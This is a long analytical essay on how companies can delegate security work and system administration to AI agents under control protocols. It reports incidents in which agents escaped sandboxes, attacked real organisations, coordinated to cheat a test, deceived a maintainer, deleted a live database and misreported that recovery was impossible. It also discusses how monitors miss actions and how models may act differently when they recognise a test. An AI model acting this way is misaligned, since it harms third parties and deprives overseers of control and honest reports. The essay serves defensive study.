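| Partly | Designing and analysing new experiments; writing code for training systems; testing models for bad behaviour; monitoring training runs; looking for weaknesses in cryptography | Judge what the results mean, look for what the agent left out, and decide who may use or see the results |
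| Poorly | Choosing research directions; judging whether findings from weak models apply to stronger ones; combining many studies into a verdict that a new model is safe | Make the judgement themselves, or defer to the agent |

Tasks in the top row are the best place to begin, but some are more useful to delegate than others. Delegation helps most with problems that split into many short, separate experiments, because agents succeed more often at short tasks and a company can run many agents at once. It helps less with a theory that depends on one unsolved question, since extra agents may all get stuck at the same point. A company should also ask how much an answer would help. It could easily produce many studies that explain half of a model's behaviour and still miss dangerous behaviour in the other half.

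The middle row probably contains most of the research that AI companies want to automate. Monitoring training runs belongs there because people can measure an agent's performance by deliberately adding a few harmless faults and counting how many it reports. An agent could score well by reporting ordinary faults and still conceal the ones that matter to it, so a separate monitor should watch the same runs.

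Agents can still contribute to the tasks in the bottom row. An agent can propose ten research directions, list the strongest objections to each, and leave the choice to people. People can also ask it to turn part of its advice into a prediction. If the agent recommends a direction because it expects a certain effect, a small experiment may show within a week whether the effect exists. Carlsmith notes that some questions about deceptive AI were purely theoretical until models improved enough for researchers to test them. A task can therefore move up the table when somebody invents a better check, or down when the agents' work becomes too complicated for the existing one.

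## Delegating security work on live networks

Security work often leaves little time for review, and it makes agents harder to control in other ways. An agent that defends a network has to connect to it, and often to outside services as well, so it can't do much of the job in a sealed sandbox. It needs to know how to break into systems in order to find weak points, and that knowledge could also help it get past its own restrictions. It also comes into contact with systems that its operator doesn't own, such as a supplier's server or the computer an attack seems to come from. A company can authorise an agent to probe its own network and can restore that network from a backup, but it can't do either for systems that belong to someone else.

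The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from tests of AI models' hacking abilities at three organisations in 2026. All the tests used capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The exercises tested attack, but an agent defending a live network would need many of the same skills and connections.

### The UK institute's test

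In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested seven models in 122 runs of exercises on two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately allowed internet access to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

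Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

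Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, took 17 of the 19 actions. Most of these belonged to a single line of activity, so the number of runs better measures how often the model misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misbehavior in 9 of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs.

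The institute had no dedicated real-time monitor for the test. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Earlier detection could have ended the activity days sooner, a much larger gain than any from a faster response to the alert.

In some runs of the exercises, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off-limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

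### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar problems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake at Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left a connection open.

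The search missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Reviewing a small random sample of runs would probably have found nothing. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so reviewers who read a random 1% (about 1,400) would have had a 6% chance of opening any of the six. Anthropic also couldn't have relied on complaints, because the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

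The four models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping, and it then broke into an outside machine.

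To compare models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. One was an attack exercise that an agent could solve only by going out of bounds. Another gave agents ordinary programming and data work that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox.

| Model, roughly from older to newer | Runs with a severely harmful action in the attack exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
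|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox became much rarer in newer models, except in Mythos 5. The results of the attack exercise were less reassuring because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though they did far better than Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

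The exact rates mean little outside the test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work would present an impossible task with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when their output stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected the test. That question is getting harder to settle, because awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, against 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's finding quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

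### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

The compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July was part of a larger incident. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate reached the internet, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to cheat on their test. The internet connection was already open at the UK institute and at Irregular, but OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Even a correctly configured sandbox may therefore fail to hold an agent that is good at finding software flaws.

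OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to tasks that the agents had no safe way to give up on. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI was already using monitors that read models' reasoning, though not on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them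 to look only at July 7 to 13, which excludes the May warnings.

### Containment or alignment

Simon Willison (2026) considers the UK incident mainly a failure of containment. He was surprised that the institute had no network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Anthropic said something similar about its own incidents in July, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

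By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers replayed parts of the incidents and altered the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

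Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion for the UK institute. In simulated versions of the July test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

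Training may explain part of the difference. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. It had weak evidence that these exercises made models lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. The company now considers omitting them a mistake.

Better instructions might have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to access the real company's system in about 69% of runs. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated access as permitted.

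Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, and a model with better judgement would have stopped when it found itself on the internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts both points but says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That is the right standard for a control protocol, but it is much harder to meet in live defensive work, where the agent needs some of the connections that the testers could have closed. Someone who delegates that work therefore depends more on the agent's alignment than a tester does.

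The tests are limited evidence about ordinary use because the models were running without their usual safeguards, on tasks that called for attacks. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

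This is only partly reassuring for security teams, because safeguards that block attacks also block some legitimate defensive work. Anthropic gives approved partners access to Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so some defenders work under conditions similar to those in the tests. More general monitors gave uneven protection. The automated check in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews work afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. It therefore makes sense for at least one monitor to judge an agent's actions without seeing its reasoning.

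### The rules since August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for cyber tests run by the company and its outside partners. By default, a test has no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution.

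Every prompt has to list the permitted targets and actions and phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and may lead the model to conclude that what it has found isn't the real internet. A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and ends the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

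The UK institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. For its Astra model, this requirement also covers every use as an agent. After one of the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants to automate such shutdowns.

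Outside testing has become harder to arrange. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for part of August, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company later withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release tests. With fewer outside tests, companies and governments would know less about what these models can do.

The rules are least complete for tasks that need the internet. Anthropic says only that it will work with testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. A short list of permitted addresses helps if someone knows in advance which addresses the agent will need. A gateway that let agents download files but not post anything would probably have prevented much of what happened at the UK institute. But an agent that has to warn a supplier, or ask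 an internet provider to block an attacker, must be able to send messages.

Unlike defenders, testers can also stop when there is an alert. Pausing an experiment for a false alarm wastes some computing time, but a hospital that disconnected its network at every severe alert would soon harm patients.

### Finding flaws and drafting fixes

Some defensive work can be done away from a live network. A company that wants to find flaws in its software can give an agent a copy in a sandbox that has no customer data, working passwords or outside connections. To show that a flaw is real, the agent can supply a demonstration for staff to run on a separate copy. A demonstration that fails wastes only a little of their time.

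Staff will find it harder to tell whether the agent has left a flaw out of its report. They can plant known flaws and count how many the agent reports, and they can run a different tool over the same code. An offline copy also leaves out many of the mistakes people make when setting up a live system. In Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Examining the software alone would not reveal weak passwords.

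The sandbox needs to be stronger than for most research, because the agent's job is to find flaws in software and the sandbox is software. The findings also need protection. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that the abilities that help defenders find weaknesses and automate repairs also help attackers work on a larger scale. Before the agent starts work, the company should decide who can read the findings, as with weaknesses in cryptography.

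Drafting a fix also suits control well, because the fix does nothing until somebody installs it. Before then, staff can check that the demonstration no longer works, that the program still passes its other tests, and that the change touches only the faulty part. A misaligned agent could still hide a new weakness in the repair, so someone who knows the code should read it. The review is easier if the company insists on small changes and refuses any that also tidy up unrelated code.

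The main constraint is likely to be the audit budget. If agents find fifty flaws a week and staff can review only ten fixes, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows by forty a week. Reviewers should probably start with programs exposed to the internet, and the company may do better to slow the search than to approve fixes that nobody has read.

### Deploying the fix

Deployment is the first step that changes a live system, but an agent doesn't need administrator powers to do it. A company can apply least privilege by letting the agent release only the exact version a person approved, through ordinary installation software, and restore the previous version if something breaks.

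The agent can install an update on a few machines first and continue only if they keep working. This matters because withdrawing a bad update doesn't always undo its effects. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after little more than an hour, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

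Deploying a fix slowly also carries risk. Once a fix for widely used software is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, which puts every unpatched machine in more danger. A company can prepare by deciding in advance how quickly an agent may move from one group of machines to the next, and which results must make it stop. Control protocols work fairly well for deployment under these conditions, but poorly if a fix has to reach every machine at once or alters data that the company can't restore.

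### Responding to a live attack

During an attack, the agent's work is harder to limit in advance because it may have to read records from almost any system in the company. With read-only access, it can't change anything, but it can still learn a great deal. The intruder may also have left text in those records to mislead the agent.

Agents can be too ready to trust such messages. OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them, and one dropped its objections to an unauthorised action after another told it to go ahead. A defending agent might meet an attacking agent built on the same model, so a company shouldn't assume that the two will behave as opponents. A safer design prevents the agent that reads the intruder's files from acting on its conclusions, and requires it to pass its findings to a person or to a separate system with a short list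 of permitted responses.

Recovering from an attack requires even more power. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. Rebuilding a machine can destroy evidence, and whoever replaces the credentials may see the new ones. An agent that did all this would hold much of the access an intruder wants. Recovery is usually less urgent than stopping the attack, so people can approve these steps one at a time.

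### What it costs to wait

The hardest decisions concern the first minutes, when disconnecting a machine could stop an intruder and nobody has approved it yet. Let g be the chance that an alarm is genuine, h the damage an intruder does per minute, L the number of minutes that approval takes, and c the cost of disconnecting the machine for a false alarm. If disconnecting the machine stops the damage, and a person would eventually make the right decision, acting at once is cheaper on average when

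ghL > (1 − g)c

The left side is the expected damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of a needless interruption. The table assumes that an intruder does $1,000 of damage a minute and that approval takes 30 minutes.

| Action | Chance the alarm is genuine | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one laptop | 5% | $200 | $1,500 | $190 |
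| Take the online shop down | 5% | $20,000 | $1,500 | $19,000 |
| Take the online shop down | 90% | $20,000 | $27,000 | $2,000 |

An agent should disconnect the laptop immediately, even though the alarm is probably false. On the same evidence, it should wait for a person before closing the shop, but if the alarm is 90% likely to be genuine, it should close the shop without waiting. The company can change that last answer by responding faster. If someone were always on duty and could decide in two minutes, waiting would cost $1,800, slightly less than closing the shop at once.

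Damage rarely builds up this evenly. An intruder may do little for hours and then copy the whole customer database in a minute, so an average can understate the danger of waiting at the wrong moment. Still, people may have more time than "machine speed" suggests. OpenAI's agents took about a day to spread from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters, and each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. In those cases, a half-hour wait for approval would have mattered much less than the days in which nobody noticed. Later attackers may well be faster, which is an argument for delegating some defence early, but the agent's actions would be no easier to check.

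The calculation also assumes honest reporting of attacks. A misaligned agent that both raises alarms and acts on them could invent an attack to justify shutting down a system, or hide a real attack. The alarm that prompts any disruptive action should therefore come at least partly from a system the agent can't influence.

A company can limit the remaining risk by narrowing the agent's emergency powers. Suppose the agent can disconnect up to five laptops an hour, at a cost of $200 each, but can't reconnect them, read their files or change anyone's permissions. Misusing this power could cost the company at most about $1,000 an hour, plus the damage from any real attack the agent ignored. The powers should also expire unless a person renews them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues more broadly for repeated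 authorisation, staged deployment and live monitoring, because tests before release can't reveal everything.

No such limit works for an action that is urgent, hard to undo and hard to judge. Shutting down a hospital's records system during a suspected attack could endanger patients, and so could leaving it running. Disabling every administrator's account might lock out the intruder or the only people who could help. Interfering with someone else's server could harm a third party that never agreed to the risk, and the company may have no legal right to do it. For these actions, a company can pay qualified people to be on duty at all hours, accept the damage an attacker does while it waits for people to decide, or let the agent decide.

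## Delegating administrative roles with broad access

Most limits on an agent depend on an administrator, who sets its permissions, records its actions and decides whose approval it needs. If the agent is the administrator, it may hold all of those powers. System administrators install software, run servers and networks and make backups, while account administrators decide who can log in and what each person can access. Much of this work is repetitive and easy to test, so companies have good reason to delegate it. Agents that advise executives and officials need far fewer permissions, but they can influence how those people use their considerable authority.

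### Power over the checks

Suppose an agent's job is to create accounts and assign permissions. It has no access to the salary database, but it can give itself that access or create a second account that has it. If it can also edit the access log, it can delete the record of this. If it maintains the approval software as well, it can change the list of required approvers. An agent that misused all of these powers could leave reviewers no evidence of the misuse.

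A bigger audit budget doesn't solve this, because an agent that controls the record can keep its worst actions out of the sample altogether.

Even without hidden aims, an agent trying to fix a fault has ordinary reasons to turn off its own restraints, because logs fill up disks, monitoring software slows servers down and approval rules delay urgent repairs. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which work like temporary passwords, during pilot use inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed the model's limited misalignment to its attempts to complete its objective by any means possible, and said prompting could correct it.

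Employers have had the same trouble with human administrators. In July 2008 Terry Childs, who ran the city of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, refused to hand over its passwords. The network kept working, but for 12 days nobody else could administer it.

*The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) discusses an October 2026 essay in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that the controls on a model have to sit outside it. Nadella draws on a 1970s security principle that no program should be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms that limit it. Microsoft sells such controls, as Brown notes, but the principle is sound regardless. It is harder to apply to an agent that maintains those mechanisms than to one that processes expenses. A company that wants an agent to administer its systems therefore has to divide the job so that the agent never maintains the permissions, logs and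 approval rules that restrain it.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long used separation of duties to prevent fraud, so that no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, brought the practice into the theory of computer security. Military systems of the time mainly protected secrets, while businesses mostly needed to keep their records accurate and their employees honest.

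Clark and Wilson give the example of a purchase, which involves authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay a nonexistent company for goods that never came. If a different person does each step, the records will match what happened unless some of them conspire. Clark and Wilson suggest choosing the people at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together.

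Their model also restricts administrators. Employees can change important data only through certified procedures, and a list shows who may run each one. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its list, and that person may not run the procedure. Every procedure also writes to an append-only log. These rules cover permissions, approvals and records, which a single administrator might otherwise control.

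Fixed roles can be impractical in a small team. Nash and Poland describe a "dynamic" version that businesses use for financial transactions. For example, a clerk may prepare one payment and approve another, as long as nobody does both for the same payment. The software has to track who did what, which is simple for a computer.

The two-person rule is stricter because two people must take part in the same step. The US military applies it to nuclear weapons and requires each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. That requirement matters as much as the number of people, because a manager who can't read a firewall rule adds very little protection by approving an agent's work.

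A second copy of the agent makes a poor approver because it may share the first copy's faults. Suppose the drafting agent and the approver each have a 2% chance of working against the company. If the two chances are independent, the probability that both are working against it is 0.04%. If the approver is a copy of the same model with the same fault, that probability is 2%, and the second approval adds no protection. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since two copies with different instructions can behave differently, but a company has no good way to know where.

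### One firewall change

The 40 computers in a company's accounts department need to send copies of their files to a new backup server every night. The firewall, which controls which machines may connect to each other, blocks these connections. If the network administrator is an AI agent, changing the firewall to allow them could go as follows.

1. The accounts manager files a request that names the computers, the server and the purpose.
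2. The agent works on a copy of the network's configuration without any passwords in it. It drafts the new rule, prepares a file that would restore the old one, and tries both in a simulated network.
3. Separate software, which the agent can't edit, lists every connection that the new rule would open or close. The list should show 40 new connections and nothing else.
4. A network engineer who neither made the request nor drafted the rule reads all of this and approves or refuses. The approval covers the exact text, so any later edit cancels it.
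5. The agent receives a login that works on this one firewall, can install only the approved file and expires after 15 minutes.
6. The firewall goes back to the old rule by itself unless the engineer confirms within ten minutes that the network still works. Some network equipment has had this feature for years.

The list of connections makes the engineer's job much easier. A single wrong digit in a firewall rule could let every computer in the company reach the backups, and a tired engineer might well miss it. But the engineer would almost certainly notice if the list had thousands of entries instead of 40.

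The arrangement depends on who holds each power, including the power to change the arrangement.

| Power | Agent | Network engineers | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and test a change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approve a change | No | Yes, unless they requested or drafted it | No |
| Install an approved change | For 15 minutes | In an emergency, two together | No |
| Edit or delete log entries | No | No | No |
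| Change who can approve, or what the agent's login allows | No | No | Two together |

If the company makes 60 changes a week and each takes ten minutes to check, an engineer spends ten hours a week on approvals. The company could let the agent make some standard changes without approval, such as renewing the certificates that prove a website's identity. If those account for 40 of the 60, the engineer's time on approvals falls to a little over three hours. Separate software should decide whether a change counts as standard, because otherwise the agent could avoid review by labeling a change as standard.

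Changes that were harmless when the engineer approved them may also become dangerous in combination, as permissions can. A connection opened in March and another opened in June might together create a path from the internet to the backups. Every month or so, somebody should therefore compare the whole network with what each department needs.

Account management can also be delegated in part. An agent can close the accounts of people who have left, because the personnel records confirm who they are and an administrator can reopen an account closed by mistake. It can give new employees the standard permissions for their job. Any further permissions need approval from whoever is responsible for the data, and people should keep the power to create other administrators.

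Password resets need more care than they seem to. In 2025 Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued its contractor Cognizant, alleging that help-desk staff had given a hacker passwords without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses at $380 million, and Cognizant denied responsibility. An AI agent on the help desk would get the same kind of calls. It can handle the reset, but callers should have to prove their identity through a check they can't persuade the agent to skip, such as a code sent to a phone already on record.

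### How much companies already allow

Few companies seem to have an arrangement like this. Zorz (2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. While 70% said their organisation now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. If both figures hold for the same group, at least 21% of the organisations have removed approvals without being able to audit everything the agents do.

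Roughly three in ten respondents would let an agent change a production environment, the live systems that customers and staff rely on, without anyone checking its work. Three-quarters had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have seen or started an action nobody had approved.

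These are managers' accounts of their own organisations, and they may be too favourable. When asked whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data, 84% said yes, far more than the 49% who could audit every action. The survey also does not show how serious the problems were.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the fewest for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks, told Zorz that organisations don't want to disrupt an agent that has become useful. He said they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely follow through.

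In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating its agents' development databases from the live ones.

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and began requiring a colleague's review for access to production systems.

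Amazon's explanation may well be right, but it hardly justifies giving agents broad access. In both cases, an agent that didn't need to be scheming could destroy a live system without anyone else's agreement. The companies' remedies would have been familiar to an administrator in the 1980s. Lemkin's case is also a reason to keep backups where the agent can't access them, and to have a person test them instead of relying on the agent's report that recovery is impossible or has gone well.

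### JPMorgan's refusal

On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase told analysts that it wouldn't let outside AI agents act in its customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to a CNBC report relayed by Brown. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) describes the policy as a block on both logging in to accounts and acting on them.

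Despite the refusal, an agent can read some information, such as a balance, through an approved connecting service, according to CNBC. It can't send money or pay a bill, and the bank gave no date for allowing more. JPMorgan is also piloting its own agent, Smart Cash, which predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money.

The bank is willing to let software move customers' money only if it controls the software. When an outside agent logs in with a customer's password, it can do everything the customer can. The bank can't narrow that access, and its records may not show whether the customer or the agent made a payment. Commercial rivalry may also have influenced the bank, since it has its own product to sell.

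There is little direct evidence of harm. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites a report by Axios that some outside tools had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. The split between permission to read accounts and permission to make payments is a more useful model for other companies than the ban itself. For example, a supplier's agent can check whether an invoice is due without having the power to pay it.

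### Advice to people who decide

An agent that provides decision support can do harm with only read and write permissions. Suppose a chief executive's agent goes through 2,000 messages and reports a day and passes on 20. Even without authority to sign contracts, it can determine which ones the chief executive hears about. Separating advice from decisions therefore gives less protection than usual, because the chief executive may know only what the agent chose to include.

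A company can use some of its audit budget to check what the agent left out. If staff read 100 of the 1,980 discarded items at random, and the agent wrongly held back ten that day, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. If the agent holds back ten every day and staff repeat the check, the chance reaches 93% by the end of the working week. But if the agent held back a single crucial report, the chance of seeing it is only 5%. Staff also have to recognise that an item mattered. For a major decision, it is better to have someone prepare a second briefing from their own sources, without seeing the agent's.

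The same problem arises in governments, where the stakes are higher. Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers eight ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, including a misaligned model undermining decisions within a major government. It concludes that catastrophic harm from use outside Anthropic is unlikely compared with harm from use inside, and is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

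Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* raises the concern that Claude Opus 4.6 might shape the information that reaches important government officials to extend its own powers or serve some other interest of its own. Anthropic thought governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk outside AI developers. To succeed, a model would have to choose what to show many people over many interactions without arousing suspicion.

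Anthropic weighed three factors that reduce the risk. It rated the model's lack of any consistent tendency to sabotage as strong, and largely sufficient to rule the risk out. It rated governments' caution about new technology as moderate, and monitoring as weak because it sees far less of what happens in a government than in its own offices. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from a judgement that the model is aligned, but a control protocol is supposed to work without that judgement. The evidence specific to government use came from what Anthropic called "a few very lightweight assessments". Anthropic also acknowledged that it might miss a backdoor, which is hidden bad behaviour that an adversary has planted in the model and that some signal triggers.

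The assumption about caution already looks weaker, at least for some kinds of government work. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese intelligence unit on religious affairs that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI increasingly lets individual officials or contractors automate work that once took whole teams. He added that AI wasn't changing whom governments target.

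Analysts who write reports are some distance from the officials who make major decisions, so these cases don't refute Anthropic's assessment. But an office that produces thousands of investigations a month can't read them all closely, and the recipients rely on the assistant's selection. The February report names two circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is credible evidence that a major government where Claude is in use relies on any language model so heavily that it strongly influences high-stakes decisions. The other is a new model being used where one of the eight routes applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see its behaviour. A classified system could plausibly fall below that number, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

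Independent reviewers have supported the overall picture, with reservations. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report. Reviewers with only a report to work from can test its reasoning but can't find out how a ministry uses the model.

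The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would put the overall risk at medium. He objects that misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances may be at least as dangerous as pervasive misalignment. For example, a model might misbehave only when it has a lot to gain. It could then behave well in every test and minor job but badly in the senior roles where it could do the most damage. No one has shown that current models do this, but a good record in junior work is weaker evidence than it seems of how a model would behave in senior work.

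### The comparison with human insiders

Companies already give broad access to people they can't fully trust. Some administrators steal data and many make mistakes, but most companies survive. One can argue that it is therefore a double standard to require an AI agent to provide guarantees that nobody would ask of an employee.

The objection is partly right. Employers separate duties because they can't be sure who is honest, and the safeguard works without their finding out. If a company has already divided a job so that no single employee can do serious damage, it can often give an agent one of the parts. In some respects an agent is easier to monitor than an employee, since software can record everything it does and nobody has to worry about its privacy. The comparison is weaker for powers that a company has never divided and instead entrusts to a few people it knows well.

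Employers vet administrators through references, background checks and years of working together, but this is far from reliable. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied a huge number of documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. The agency then introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators, and its director planned to replace about 90% of them, largely with automation. Developers can vet a model far more thoroughly by putting it through the same situation thousands of times with small changes. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real work, while an employee would find it hard to keep up a pretence through ten years in the job.

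Unlike an agent, an employee can also lose their job or go to prison. Nandakumara says the organisation that switches on an agent is accountable for it, and that the business leader who approved its use should take responsibility for the outcome. He adds that financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to answer for what AI does. This accountability gives that person a reason to be careful, but it doesn't deter the agent.

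Speed is the easiest difference between an agent and an employee to deal with. An employee deleting a thousand accounts by hand would need hours, and a colleague might notice, while an agent could do it in seconds. Software outside the agent's control can limit it to ten deletions an hour. The company loses some of the benefit of a fast administrator, but it would rarely need to delete a thousand accounts in a few hours.

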